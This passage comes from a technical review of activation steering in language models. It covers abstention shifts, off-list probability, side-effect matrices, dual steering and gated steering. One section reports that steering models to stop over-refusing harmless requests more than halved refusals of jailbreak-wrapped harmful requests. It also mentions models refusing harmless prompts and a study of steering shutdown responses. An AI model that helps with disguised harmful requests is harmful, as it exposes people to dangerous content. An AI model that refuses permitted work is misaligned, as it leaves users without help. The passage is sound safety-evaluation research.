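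Random directions changed almost nothing, but this control is weaker than it seems. The method subtracts an activation's overlap with a direction, regardless of the vector's length. A random direction usually has little overlap with an activation, so subtracting that overlap may disturb the model much less than steering does.

### Abstention without a vector

An instruction can produce a similar improvement without steering. For ambiguous age items, Li and colleagues asked the model in the prompt to abstain.

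| Model | "Unknown" rate | Stereotype rate, all items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% → 23.4% | 52.1% → 32.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% → 25.1% | 49.1% → 34.2% |

If the new abstentions had replaced both kinds of answer in proportion, the stereotype rate would have fallen to about 41% in Qwen and 37% in Mistral. Abstention alone explains a little over half of the fall in Qwen and about four fifths in Mistral. With the main steering setting, Qwen had a stereotype rate of 39.6% and an "unknown" rate of 34.8%. The instruction reduced stereotyped answers more than steering did and caused fewer abstentions. Studies of bias steering should compare it with a prompt instruction, because a vector that does no better than one sentence in the prompt has little practical value.

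Merely offering an abstention option can greatly change a model's answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions. Three recent commercial models then abstained on 34.5% of the questions on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had little effect.

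When Ling and colleagues removed the "unknown" option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Guessing would give 50%, so if each answer came from either knowledge or a guess, about a third came from knowledge. Much, but not all, of the abstention may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But in StereoSet, another bias benchmark, the third option is an unrelated sentence, and Li and colleagues found that steering barely changed how often models preferred it. The effect seems to depend on whether the model can use the option to decline to answer, whatever its wording.

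### Steering Gemma 3 towards answering

Steering can also make a model answer when it would otherwise abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

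Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, with its answers spread almost evenly over the four numbers. The gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining was large for 25 of the questions and small for the other 25. They subtracted the average activation for the small-gap questions from the average for the large-gap questions. They then added or subtracted the vector on 500 other questions, at strengths between 1.5% and 6% of the typical activation length.

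The table shows results at the two strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The last two rows give shares of all questions, calculated by multiplying the share answered by the accuracy or error rate on answered questions.

| | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
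| Correct answers, share of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

This compares two opposite interventions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions.

Steering towards confidence made the model answer an additional 59.5% of the questions. The extra answers split almost evenly into correct ones (30.1 points) and wrong ones (29.4 points), and the share of questions it answered wrongly more than tripled. Accuracy on answered questions fell by only 5.5 percentage points, so that measure alone could make the effect of steering look small.

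Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, the two settings score about 6 and 7 points per 100 questions. If a wrong answer loses two points instead, they score about −8 and −36.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model uses an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to abstain. In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability from abstention to the answers accounted for about 67% of the steering effect, and a change in the threshold for abstaining accounted for 26%. The 67% figure is weak evidence about confidence. The model always chose the most probable option, so shifting probability from abstention to the best answer is nearly the same as making the model answer instead of abstain.

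The experiment also has the encoding problem from the section on building vectors. Abstention was always option 5, and its average probability was 0.12 in one of the two groups used to build the vector and 0.27 in the other. A vector that mainly lowered the logit for "5" would produce much the same results. Varying the abstention option's number across questions would test this.

### Reported confidence in Gemma 4

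*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a follow-up experiment that separated the choice of an answer from the decision to give it. The model first chose an answer with no option to abstain. It then saw that answer again and either committed to it or replied "I don't know". Because the answer was already fixed, steering at this second stage could change only whether the model committed to it.

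Kumaran measured confidence in two ways. One was the model's rating of its answer, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The other was the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy more closely.

For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran built a vector for each measure by contrasting 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence questions. The two vectors overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers of interest, so he removed the part of each that pointed along the other. He added what remained to the activation at the prompt's last token, scaled to 12% of the activation's length, and tested the effect on 200 held-out questions.

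Steering towards low reported confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because the unsteered model abstained on only about 15% of questions. The vector for answer probability also changed the abstention rate. At least two separate directions can therefore make this model abstain, and the abstention rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

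Reported confidence and answer probability are not equally related to correctness. In four models and two datasets, Kumaran removed the part of reported confidence that answer probability could predict. In the median case, the remainder ranked a committed answer above an abstained one 64% of the time, but a correct answer above a wrong one only 49% of the time, no better than chance. Steering along that remainder may therefore make the model withdraw correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. This prediction still needs to be tested, because Kumaran's steering test measured how often the model abstained, not how many of the withdrawn answers were correct.

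### When a move to "unknown" is a success

When steering is meant to make a model more cautious, more abstention is the goal, provided that it falls on questions the model would otherwise get wrong or that have no answer. When steering is meant to move the model from one named answer to another, every move to "unknown" is a side effect, even if the original answer loses probability as intended. Some researchers instead use steering to reduce abstention. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues argue that fairness tests often count refusals as evidence of fairness, which can hide a model's preferences, so they steer the model to refuse less in order to reveal them.

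Three sets of counts can settle which of these a vector has achieved:

1. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions, before and after steering. Keep questions with a correct answer on the list separate from those where abstaining is correct.

2. Follow each question to see how many correct and how many wrong answers moved to "unknown". Abstaining at random would withdraw them in the proportions in which the model originally gave them, so a useful vector must withdraw a larger share of wrong answers than that.

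3. Compare the named answers with one another on every question, including those on which the model now abstains. With single-token options, the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not depend on the probability of "unknown", so this measures a change in preference without changing the set of questions.

Kumaran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the factual questions with and without the abstention option. Adding the option and the warning raised accuracy on answered questions from 63.7% to 69.1%. As a share of all questions, however, correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% and wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. Correct answers made up about 60% of the net reduction in answers, only slightly less than the 64% expected if the model had abstained at random.

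## Checking for changes outside the list of options

A shift to "unknown" shows up in answer counts because "unknown" is a listed option. Steering can also move probability to tokens outside the list or change how the model behaves on other tasks. The split among the listed options doesn't show either effect, so a vector that appears to move probability only from A to B may still have harmful effects elsewhere.

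### Probability that leaves the list

Rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one hides any fall in their total. In this example, the total falls from 0.98 to 0.60.

| | A | B (target) | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering, actual | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.98 |
| After steering, actual | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.60 |
| Before steering, rescaled | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
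| After steering, rescaled | 45% | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 100% |

B's rescaled share rises by half, but the model is now slightly less likely to answer B than before. Because the total probability of the listed options has fallen to 0.60, B's rescaled share would have to exceed 32.7% before its actual probability rose. The rescaled shares of C and D also rise, although both options lost probability. Rescaled shares are still the right figures for comparing the options with one another, but they should be reported with the total.

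*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses prompts with two answers, one that stops the model and one that keeps it running. The experimenters record the total probability of both answers as well as the preference between them, so they can tell a change of preference from a drop in the probability of both answers. They also add together the probabilities of each answer letter with and without a leading space, because these are separate tokens. Otherwise, a vector that only made the model write a space before the letter would seem to move probability away from the listed answers.

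Correcting for the model's letter preferences does not solve the problem. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) points out that such corrections apply only to the scored options and assume that the model is about to answer at the position where the researcher reads the probabilities.

The total probability on the options may be low because the model is about to write "The answer is B" or to reason before answering, rather than because steering has damaged it. Letting the model continue can show which is the case. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the researchers gave a Qwen model up to 384 tokens to finish when it began with a block of reasoning. If it still gave no answer, they counted the response as invalid, separately from correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Without steering, 121 of its 4,000 answers were invalid. At the main steering strength, 108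 were invalid, compared with 124 in an unsteered rerun, so steering did not add to the problem, although the steered count alone would have suggested that it did.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) plots invalid answers against steering strength. This kind of plot also shows whether the model starts choosing the target option more often before or after it stops giving valid answers.

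Measuring only the listed options can also affect how researchers build the vector. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on moral dilemmas with two possible actions. When building the vector, they gave more weight to dilemmas where added context made the model more likely to break a moral rule, and they calculated this likelihood from the logits of A and B alone. A dilemma where the two letters together had 2% of the probability could therefore count as much as one where they had 98%.

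### What a general ability test can miss

Even if the total stays at 0.98, the test covers only one kind of prompt. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls an intervention specific if it changes only the intended property, and distinguishes three kinds of specificity. The last column applies them to a vector that moves answers from "taboo" to "expected".

| Kind | What should stay the same | Possible test |
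|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Exam questions and ordinary text |
| Control | Closely related behaviour | Questions where "taboo" is the right answer |
| Robust | The related behaviour when inputs change | Those questions with misleading context added |

Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They wanted the models to keep refusing harmful requests. To test robustness, they put a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of each harmful request. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of vector.

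| | Unsteered | Average difference | Classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Safety with a jailbreak added | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Steering with the classifier's direction doesn't lower scores on either ability test, but it reduces safety under jailbreaks by more than half. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in every combination of model and method, even though the researchers had included examples of correct refusals when building the vectors. They suggest that jailbreaks make the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to help with harmless requests also encourages it to help with disguised harmful ones. The evidence for this explanation is a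 two-dimensional projection of one model's activations.

General tests can miss damage from steering. The average-difference vector lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points, which Goyal and Daumé count as not significant, but with 500 questions per test, a real loss of several points can go undetected. Gemma-2B scored zero on GSM8K before steering because it did not follow the required answer format, so its score could not fall. When the researchers graded it more leniently, they found similar results with and without steering.

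Sauter and Schirmer's study shows the same weakness in a two-option test. Their vector for emotional context lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3 points, but it had larger effects on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. At the strongest negative setting, accuracy on the commonsense subtest fell from 70.8% to 58.6%. At the strongest positive setting, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 78.3% on the virtue subtest and from 70.1% to 61.2% on the utilitarianism subtest.

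The ETHICS average fell by only about 3 points when steering in either direction, partly because two of its five subtests stayed at exactly 49.7% and 50.1% at every strength. The model was probably giving the same answer to every question in those subtests, so any damage would not have shown up in their scores. Without them, the average fell by 4.5 points at the negative setting and 5.4 at the positive one.

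Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such effects more widely. They used five methods to change refusal, hallucination or bias in three models, and tested the results on 18 datasets covering nine areas. They summarise the side effects of each intervention as its entanglement, calculated over the datasets outside the target's area:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

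Squaring prevents gains from cancelling losses, but the result can still hide a large change on one dataset. A fall of 20 points on one of 16 datasets, with no change on the others, gives an entanglement of only 5 points.

Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points. Scores for social behaviours (such as flattering the user) and for moral and political judgements changed by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning tests were therefore the least likely of those used to reveal a side effect, yet many steering studies rely on similar tests. Side effects also differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

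### A matrix of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* describes a systematic way to find which behaviours a steering vector affects. The study covers 67 behaviours, from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In its cross-effect matrix, each row is a steered behaviour and each column is a measured one. The main analysis kept a row only if steering changed the intended behaviour, which left 47 to 52 rows per model.

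To fill a row of the matrix, the researchers find the widest range of strengths at which the steered text remains fluent. They steer at five evenly spaced strengths within that range, on 96 prompts from six settings such as coding and emotional support, and sample four responses each time. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rates every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, the researchers fit a straight line to the ratings against strength. Each entry in the row is the average slope for one behaviour across the prompts. They report the size of an effect as the entry multiplied by the width of the range, which gives the total change in the rating from one end to the other.

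To separate effects from noise, the researchers tested whether each average slope differed from zero by more than its variation across prompts would explain. With more than 3,000 entries per model, many would appear significant by chance in an ordinary test. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%, and set the entries that were not significant to zero. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts agreed well (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86). Steering along random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, though this control was small.

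Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 rating points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was a rise of 1.09 points in initiative when the researchers steered towards clear explanations of policy. All the steering strengths were within the range that passed the fluency check, except for three behaviours in Gemma-3-4B that the researchers steered too strongly. Fluent text is therefore no evidence that a vector has left other behaviours unchanged.

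The method can also miss damage. Each range of steering strengths extends equally far in the negative and positive directions, so if a behaviour gets worse in both, the slope is close to zero and the matrix shows no effect. The researchers tested for curved relationships, but only among entries that were already significant. It is safer to also compare each strength with the unsteered model.

About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed one pattern of responses becoming more elaborate or more terse. A single measure of elaboration would therefore detect many side effects, but about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern. Safety behaviours also differed between model families.

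### Forecasting side effects

The similarity between two steering vectors does not reliably predict side effects, though it is commonly used as a shortcut for doing so. Similarity is symmetric, but the side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is applied. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal.

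The researchers' own forecast needs only text from the unsteered model. They train a linear probe r to recognise each behaviour from the activations at a later layer, and a matrix W to predict those activations from the ones at the injection layer. The forecast effect of a steering vector v is

forecast = (Wv) · r

For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was much worse at ranking the effects. Its forecasts had correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, whereas repeating the measurement would give correlations of 0.79 to 0.91.

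The forecast is therefore useful for choosing which behaviours to test, but it cannot replace testing them. A behaviour's average response to other vectors predicted the size of an effect better than the forecast did. The researchers released their matrices, so anyone steering the same three models can look up which behaviours change most easily. The exact sizes are less certain than the pattern, because one person's blind ratings agreed closely enough with the judge's on only four of 15 behaviours.

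### Comparing steering with a prompt

A matrix of this kind does not show whether another way of changing the model would have done less harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method was meant to make the model include a given concept in its responses, and a judge model scored how clearly it did so on a scale from 0 to 2.

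Yang and colleagues measured side effects in eleven ways. Two are judge scores for fluency and relevance to the user's instruction. The other nine cover exam knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction following, two kinds of bias score, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. They expressed each loss as a fraction of the measure's full range and averaged the eleven fractions.

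Damage generally grew with the effect on the target. A-PSR is a learned method that adds vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model, with an average side effect of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the larger one, with an average side effect of 0.12. An average of 0.12 could mean that all eleven measures lost 12% of their range, or that two lost 66% and the other nine did not change, so the individual measures matter too.

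At low strength, some vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU. Reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the improvement depended on the vector's direction and was not a general benefit of small disturbances. Because weak steering can raise accuracy, a test at one low strength can make a vector look beneficial even if it does damage at higher strengths.

Some activation methods had a stronger effect on the target than an instruction in the prompt, but all of these also had a larger average side effect. Yang and colleagues checked whether this result depended on weighting the eleven measures equally. It held for more than 99.8% of randomly drawn weightings, and for 89 to 92% when the draw favoured weightings dominated by a few measures.

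The average-difference vector, the kind that CAA uses, did particularly badly. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept score by 0.31, while the prompt raised it by 0.96. It also lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, while the prompt lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01. But Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer methods, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap. Making a model mention an unrelated concept is also likely to disturb its text more than changing which option it picks.

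Five of the eleven measures come from benchmarks that Yang and colleagues scored using only the logits of the candidate answers. If a vector stopped the model from answering with a listed option, these scores might not change. Siu and colleagues instead searched the model's written response for the correct answer on several multiple-choice tests. That method counts a response outside the list as wrong, but it cannot show whether the model lost knowledge or only changed the format of its answer. Recording the options' total probability would help with both problems.

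### Which checks to run

For a multiple-choice study, most of the useful checks are cheap. The sample sizes below are starting points.

| Check | Extra work | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the options at every strength | None, if the script saves the full distribution | Probability leaving the list |
| Short continuations on 100 questions | 100 responses per setting | Whether the model still gives a listed answer |
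| Change in next-token probabilities on 200 ordinary prompts | 200 short runs per setting | General disturbance |
| 200 questions where the old answer is correct | 200 short runs per lettering | Damage to closely related judgements |
| The same questions reworded, with misleading context or without options | A few hundred runs | Damage that the original format hides |
| One general ability test | A few hundred runs | Loss of unrelated knowledge |

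Good evidence supports the check on ordinary prompts. Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. When they dropped this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The version without options matters because multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions about the same vector, as Gao and colleagues found.

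The unsteered model should score well above guessing on any ability test, or the test has little room to show a loss. The researcher should also decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Requiring no loss would be unrealistic, because Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that steering a perfectly trained model raises its cross-entropy. The researcher should run the same checks on random vectors and a prompt instruction.

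A full cross-effect matrix is excessive for a study of one vector. It requires steering all 67 behaviours, which takes about 128,000 responses per model and, going by the published running times, 180 to 210 GPU-hours. A single vector needs only one row of the matrix, which takes 1,920 responses and roughly three GPU-hours. Running that row is reasonable if people will use the vector outside the test, but unnecessary if the claim concerns only the answers to one set of questions.

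The eleven-measure suite is most useful for comparing steering methods. A study of social norms does not particularly need a mathematics benchmark, but it should test other moral judgements. If a vector affects refusal or will be used in a product, tests with harmful requests and jailbreaks are necessary even when the multiple-choice results show no unwanted changes.

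## Reducing the off-target effects

Several methods try to keep a steering vector's effect on the target while limiting its other effects. They differ in what they hold fixed, such as the probability of unrelated words, the score of "unknown" or the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A method that prevents one off-target effect may therefore not reduce another.

### What dual steering tries to hold fixed

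Dual steering has the most developed theory. Park, Nief and colleagues introduce it in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* with the prompt "He is my" and a vector meant to turn male words into female ones. Ideally, steering would move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend", which has no gender, unchanged.

On a four-option question, dual steering would aim to move probability from A to B and leave C and D unchanged, whereas the proportional baseline would reduce both C and D. Neither aim is right for every study, but researchers should choose one in advance, because a vector can meet one without meeting the other.

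### Why adding a probe vector can feed "friend"

The vector here is a linear probe, a list of weights β that scores how strongly the model's final state h expresses the concept. The score gives the female words' share of the probability in pairs such as "father" and "mother":

female share = σ(β·h + b)

The logistic function σ turns any score into a probability, and b is a constant. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to h.

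Suppose each word's row in the unembedding matrix has two numbers, one for gender and one for kinship. "Father" is (−1, 1), "mother" is (1, 1) and "friend" is (0, 0). The probe points along the gender axis, so adding it lowers the logit of "father", raises the logit of "mother" by the same amount and doesn't change the logit of "friend". The table compares this with the ideal change.

| | father | mother | friend |
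|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Adding the probe until "mother" draws level | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Ideal change at the same point | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Adding the probe until "mother" has 99% of the pair | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| Ideal change at the same point | 1% | 69% | 30% |

"Friend" first gains eight points, because "father" loses more weight than "mother" gains. It then loses far more than it gained.

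Park and colleagues trace the off-target effects to the choice of distance measure. A probe scores states, and adding its weights to a state is the shortest way to raise that score only if we measure distance in the residual stream. Equal distances there can produce very different changes in the output probabilities.

### Moving the expected output vector

Dual steering adds the probe to the expected output vector, which is the average of all the unembedding rows uᵢ, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

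φ = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

In the example, φ starts at (−0.5, 0.7). Moving it along the gender axis to (0, 0.7) requires "father" and "mother" to be equally likely, with a combined probability of 70%. The only solution is 35% for each and 30% for the third option, which is the ideal change.

Mixing two prompts shows the same difference. MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, assigns each image a probability for a given caption. Averaging its states for "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a black-and-white dog much more probable than it was under either caption, because averaging states favours outputs that fit both. Averaging the expected output vectors instead gave a mixture of the two original distributions.

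Dual steering also works for answer letters. If we count only the four options, moving φ along the row for B minus the row for A transfers probability from A to B and leaves C and D unchanged. But anyone who can edit the final state can edit the four logits directly, so dual steering is more useful when a concept covers many words. It also can't fix a steering vector that tracks the options' letters instead of their meanings.

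### The theorem and its assumptions

By the theorem, of all the states that reach a given probe score, dual steering leads to the one whose output distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original, if such a state exists. The φ of that state differs from the starting φ by a multiple of β.

To measure off-target change, Park and colleagues merge each pair of male and female words into one entry, so that "father" and "mother" both count as "parent", and keep neutral words such as "friend" as separate entries. Dual steering changes this merged distribution as little as possible under two assumptions. First, the probe must be exact, meaning that in all states with the same score, the female word has the same share of its pair's probability. Second, that share must be the same in every pair. If "mother" has 80% of its pair's probability, "aunt" must have 80% of its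 own.

The proof splits the divergence into two terms:

total divergence = (pairs' starting probability) × (divergence in the male–female split) + (off-target divergence)

At a fixed probe score, the first term is constant, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target part. Park and colleagues argue that plain addition of a vector built as an average difference minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. The first term then contains the pairs' probability after steering, so moving probability from the pairs to "friend" lowers that term.

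The theorem guarantees the smallest off-target change at a given probe score, but that change may still be large. The probe assumption also failed in the experiments, where states produced by dual steering usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural states with the same probe score.

### The update, step by step

We cannot set φ to any value we like, because it must remain a possible average of the unembedding rows. In the example, the gender coordinate can't exceed 0.7 while the kinship coordinate stays at 0.7. The method therefore takes many small steps. It uses the fact that a small change Δh in the state changes φ by about CΔh, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the current probabilities.

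1. Calculate the token probabilities and keep the 20,000 most probable tokens.
2. Use these tokens to define C.
3. Solve (C + rI)v = β for v, where I is the identity matrix and r is 0.005.
4. Rescale v to length one, multiply it by a step size and add it to h.
5. Repeat with the new probabilities until the target words have 99.99% of the pairs' total.

The constant r is needed because a confident model may leave almost no variation along the concept. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", C contains no difference between male and female words, and the equation has no solution without r. With r, the first steps spread the probability over more tokens until the concept begins to vary. In the extreme case, v points almost along β, so dual steering initially works like plain addition and may offer little protection against off-target effects.

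An approximate solver with 20 iterations avoids building C in full. By a rough count, each step of the path still takes about as much arithmetic as generating one token with a 4-billion-parameter model. A path of 100 steps is practical for one answer letter but takes a lot of computation if repeated for every token of a long response.

### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with four concepts. Three changed the form of a verb, and one changed English words to French. They collected more than 300 word pairs and took contexts from web text, using only contexts in which the three most probable tokens belonged to the relevant group and together had at least 70% of the probability. For MetaCLIP-2, they used photographs and generated images of coloured shapes, with concepts that included changing yellow to green and carrot to broccoli.

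They compared the methods at equal levels of success on the target, using three off-target measures:

- the total probability of all the pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the merged distributions before and after steering;
- the change in each merged entry's reciprocal rank, weighted by its original probability. A fall from first to second place counts as 0.5, and one from tenth to eleventh as about 0.01.

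Dual steering generally did better on all three. In one Gemma example, the likely next words were "maintain" and "operate". Dual steering moved their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while plain addition first moved much of it to "to". When the researchers steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, plain addition temporarily made an image containing both animals the top result.

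Plain addition does about as well as dual steering when the pairs' total probability stays nearly constant. This can happen if the pairs start with almost all the probability and the vector raises their words more than the neutral ones. The ordinary average-difference vector often met this condition, and for several concepts it kept the KL divergence low. But the ranking of the off-target entries could still change considerably, so dual steering still did better on the third measure.

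All these tests changed the final state, just before the softmax. Most steering happens at intermediate layers, where Park and colleagues did not test the method. *FishBack* (2026) and *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) apply the geometry at earlier layers by replacing C with JᵀCJ, where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. This requires more computation because J has to be recalculated for each prompt.

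### Building a vector from option gradients

Li and colleagues designed another method to stop steering on BBQ from moving answers to "unknown". It works at an intermediate layer and starts from gradients instead of average activations. An option's gradient is the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit fastest. They average the gradients for the anti-stereotype option, the stereotype option and "unknown" over half of the question templates, then calculate

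preference direction = g(anti-stereotype) − g(stereotype)

They remove the part of this direction that points along the gradient of the "unknown" logit. To a first approximation, steering along the remaining direction leaves that logit unchanged. The probability of "unknown" can still change, as that of "friend" did, because it also depends on the logits of the other two options. Holding the probability steady would require removing the part along the gradient of the log probability of "unknown" instead.

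The steering may also not move the preference the intended way. As in their other experiments, they subtract a multiple of each activation's component along the vector's direction, and whether this strengthens or weakens the stereotype depends on the sign of that component.

The table compares the gradient vector with the ordinary average difference on held-out templates, for Qwen2.5-7B at α = 8. The preference row gives the change in the rate of stereotyped answers, excluding the part due to abstention.

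| Average over 11 categories | Average difference | Gradient vector |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "unknown" rate | +7.05 points | −0.49 points |
| Change due to preference | −0.40 points | −1.60 points |
| Accuracy on disambiguated items (48.3% unsteered) | 45.8% | 49.3% |

Li and colleagues describe this as 14 times less distortion of the answer rate and a fourfold larger change in preference. Both ratios depend on increases in some categories cancelling decreases in others. If we ignore the signs, the "unknown" rate changed by 7.6 points per category with the ordinary vector and 1.5 with the gradient vector, a fivefold difference. The ordinary vector changed preferences more (9.8 points against 2.9), but its effects ranged from −16 points for disability to +28 for socioeconomic status. The gradient vector's main advantage was that it did less harm. Two thirds of its average improvement came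 from gender identity.

Ablations show that the method does not depend on its constraint on "unknown". On 500 age items at layer 18, the researchers compared removing the gradient for "unknown" with removing the gradient for the stereotype option, the gradient for the anti-stereotype option, or no gradient. All four versions lowered the "unknown" rate by 0.9 points. The version with no gradient removed reduced stereotyped preference by 2.5 points, and the other three reduced it by 3.1. The benefit therefore seems to come from using option gradients at all.

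Part of the gradient vector's benefit may also come from steering the model only weakly. In the same test, the ordinary vector reduced stereotyped preference by 13.2 points and raised the "unknown" rate by only 2.9. At the other six layers, the gradient vector changed preference by between −1.2 and +3.3 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the ordinary vector caused little abstention, it reduced stereotyped preference by 5.0 points, while the gradient vector increased it by 1.2.

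Building the vector for 160 items took 32 seconds, compared with 15 for the ordinary vector, and using it takes no more compute. It also harmed the model's predictions of general text much less. At α = 8, it raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) from 11.6 to 12.8, while the ordinary vector raised it to 101.3.

BBQ's answers are phrases, so these gradients correspond to particular answers. If the options were lettered and the answer key were fixed, the method would produce a vector for the letters, like the one Gao and colleagues built from letter gradients. To avoid this, a researcher would need to average the gradients over different letter assignments, each time using the letter assigned to the target answer.

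### Averaging over letter assignments

The same kind of averaging weakens letter-following in ordinary vectors, because weighting every letter assignment equally cancels any fixed letter component. For each NormBank contrast, Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors from all six letter assignments, rescaled the average to the original vector's length, and reran their full set of 108 combinations.

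The table shows the letter effect minus the meaning effect, so a negative value means that the vector follows meaning more strongly.

| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Under the original lettering, which is the usual test, averaging reduced the vector's effect on the gap between target and rival from 4.62 to 1.26. When the model had to write the labels out as words, averaging increased the effect from 2.85 to 3.91, so a researcher who compared the vectors only under the original lettering would choose the wrong one.

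Averaging did not make the model's judgements more sensitive to context. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the model rank situations such as a chef and an engineer cooking on a boat. Across four answer formats, ranking accuracy was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points lower than with random vectors. Even a vector that matches the meaning of "expected" perfectly can make the model more likely to choose that word for both people when it is added to both situations.

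The control covers the same six assignments used to build the vector, and its scores again exclude the third label. The method requires little extra compute. Building the vector takes six times as many runs with three options, or four times as many with rotations of four options, and using it adds no compute.

### Steering only where it is needed

Even a good vector can do damage on prompts that need no change. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce this by adjusting the strength at every token. For an added vector, their method amounts to

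h → h + g(h)·αv

At each layer, a small classifier produces the gate g(h), a number between 0 and 1. The classifier learns to separate texts that show the unwanted behaviour from neutral control texts. To fit it, the researchers average each text's activations and reduce them to five dimensions. They use only 32 examples of each kind, and running the gate adds almost no computation.

They tested it on toxic language. The table gives toxicity scores for CAA with and without the gate. In each case, they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%.

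| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

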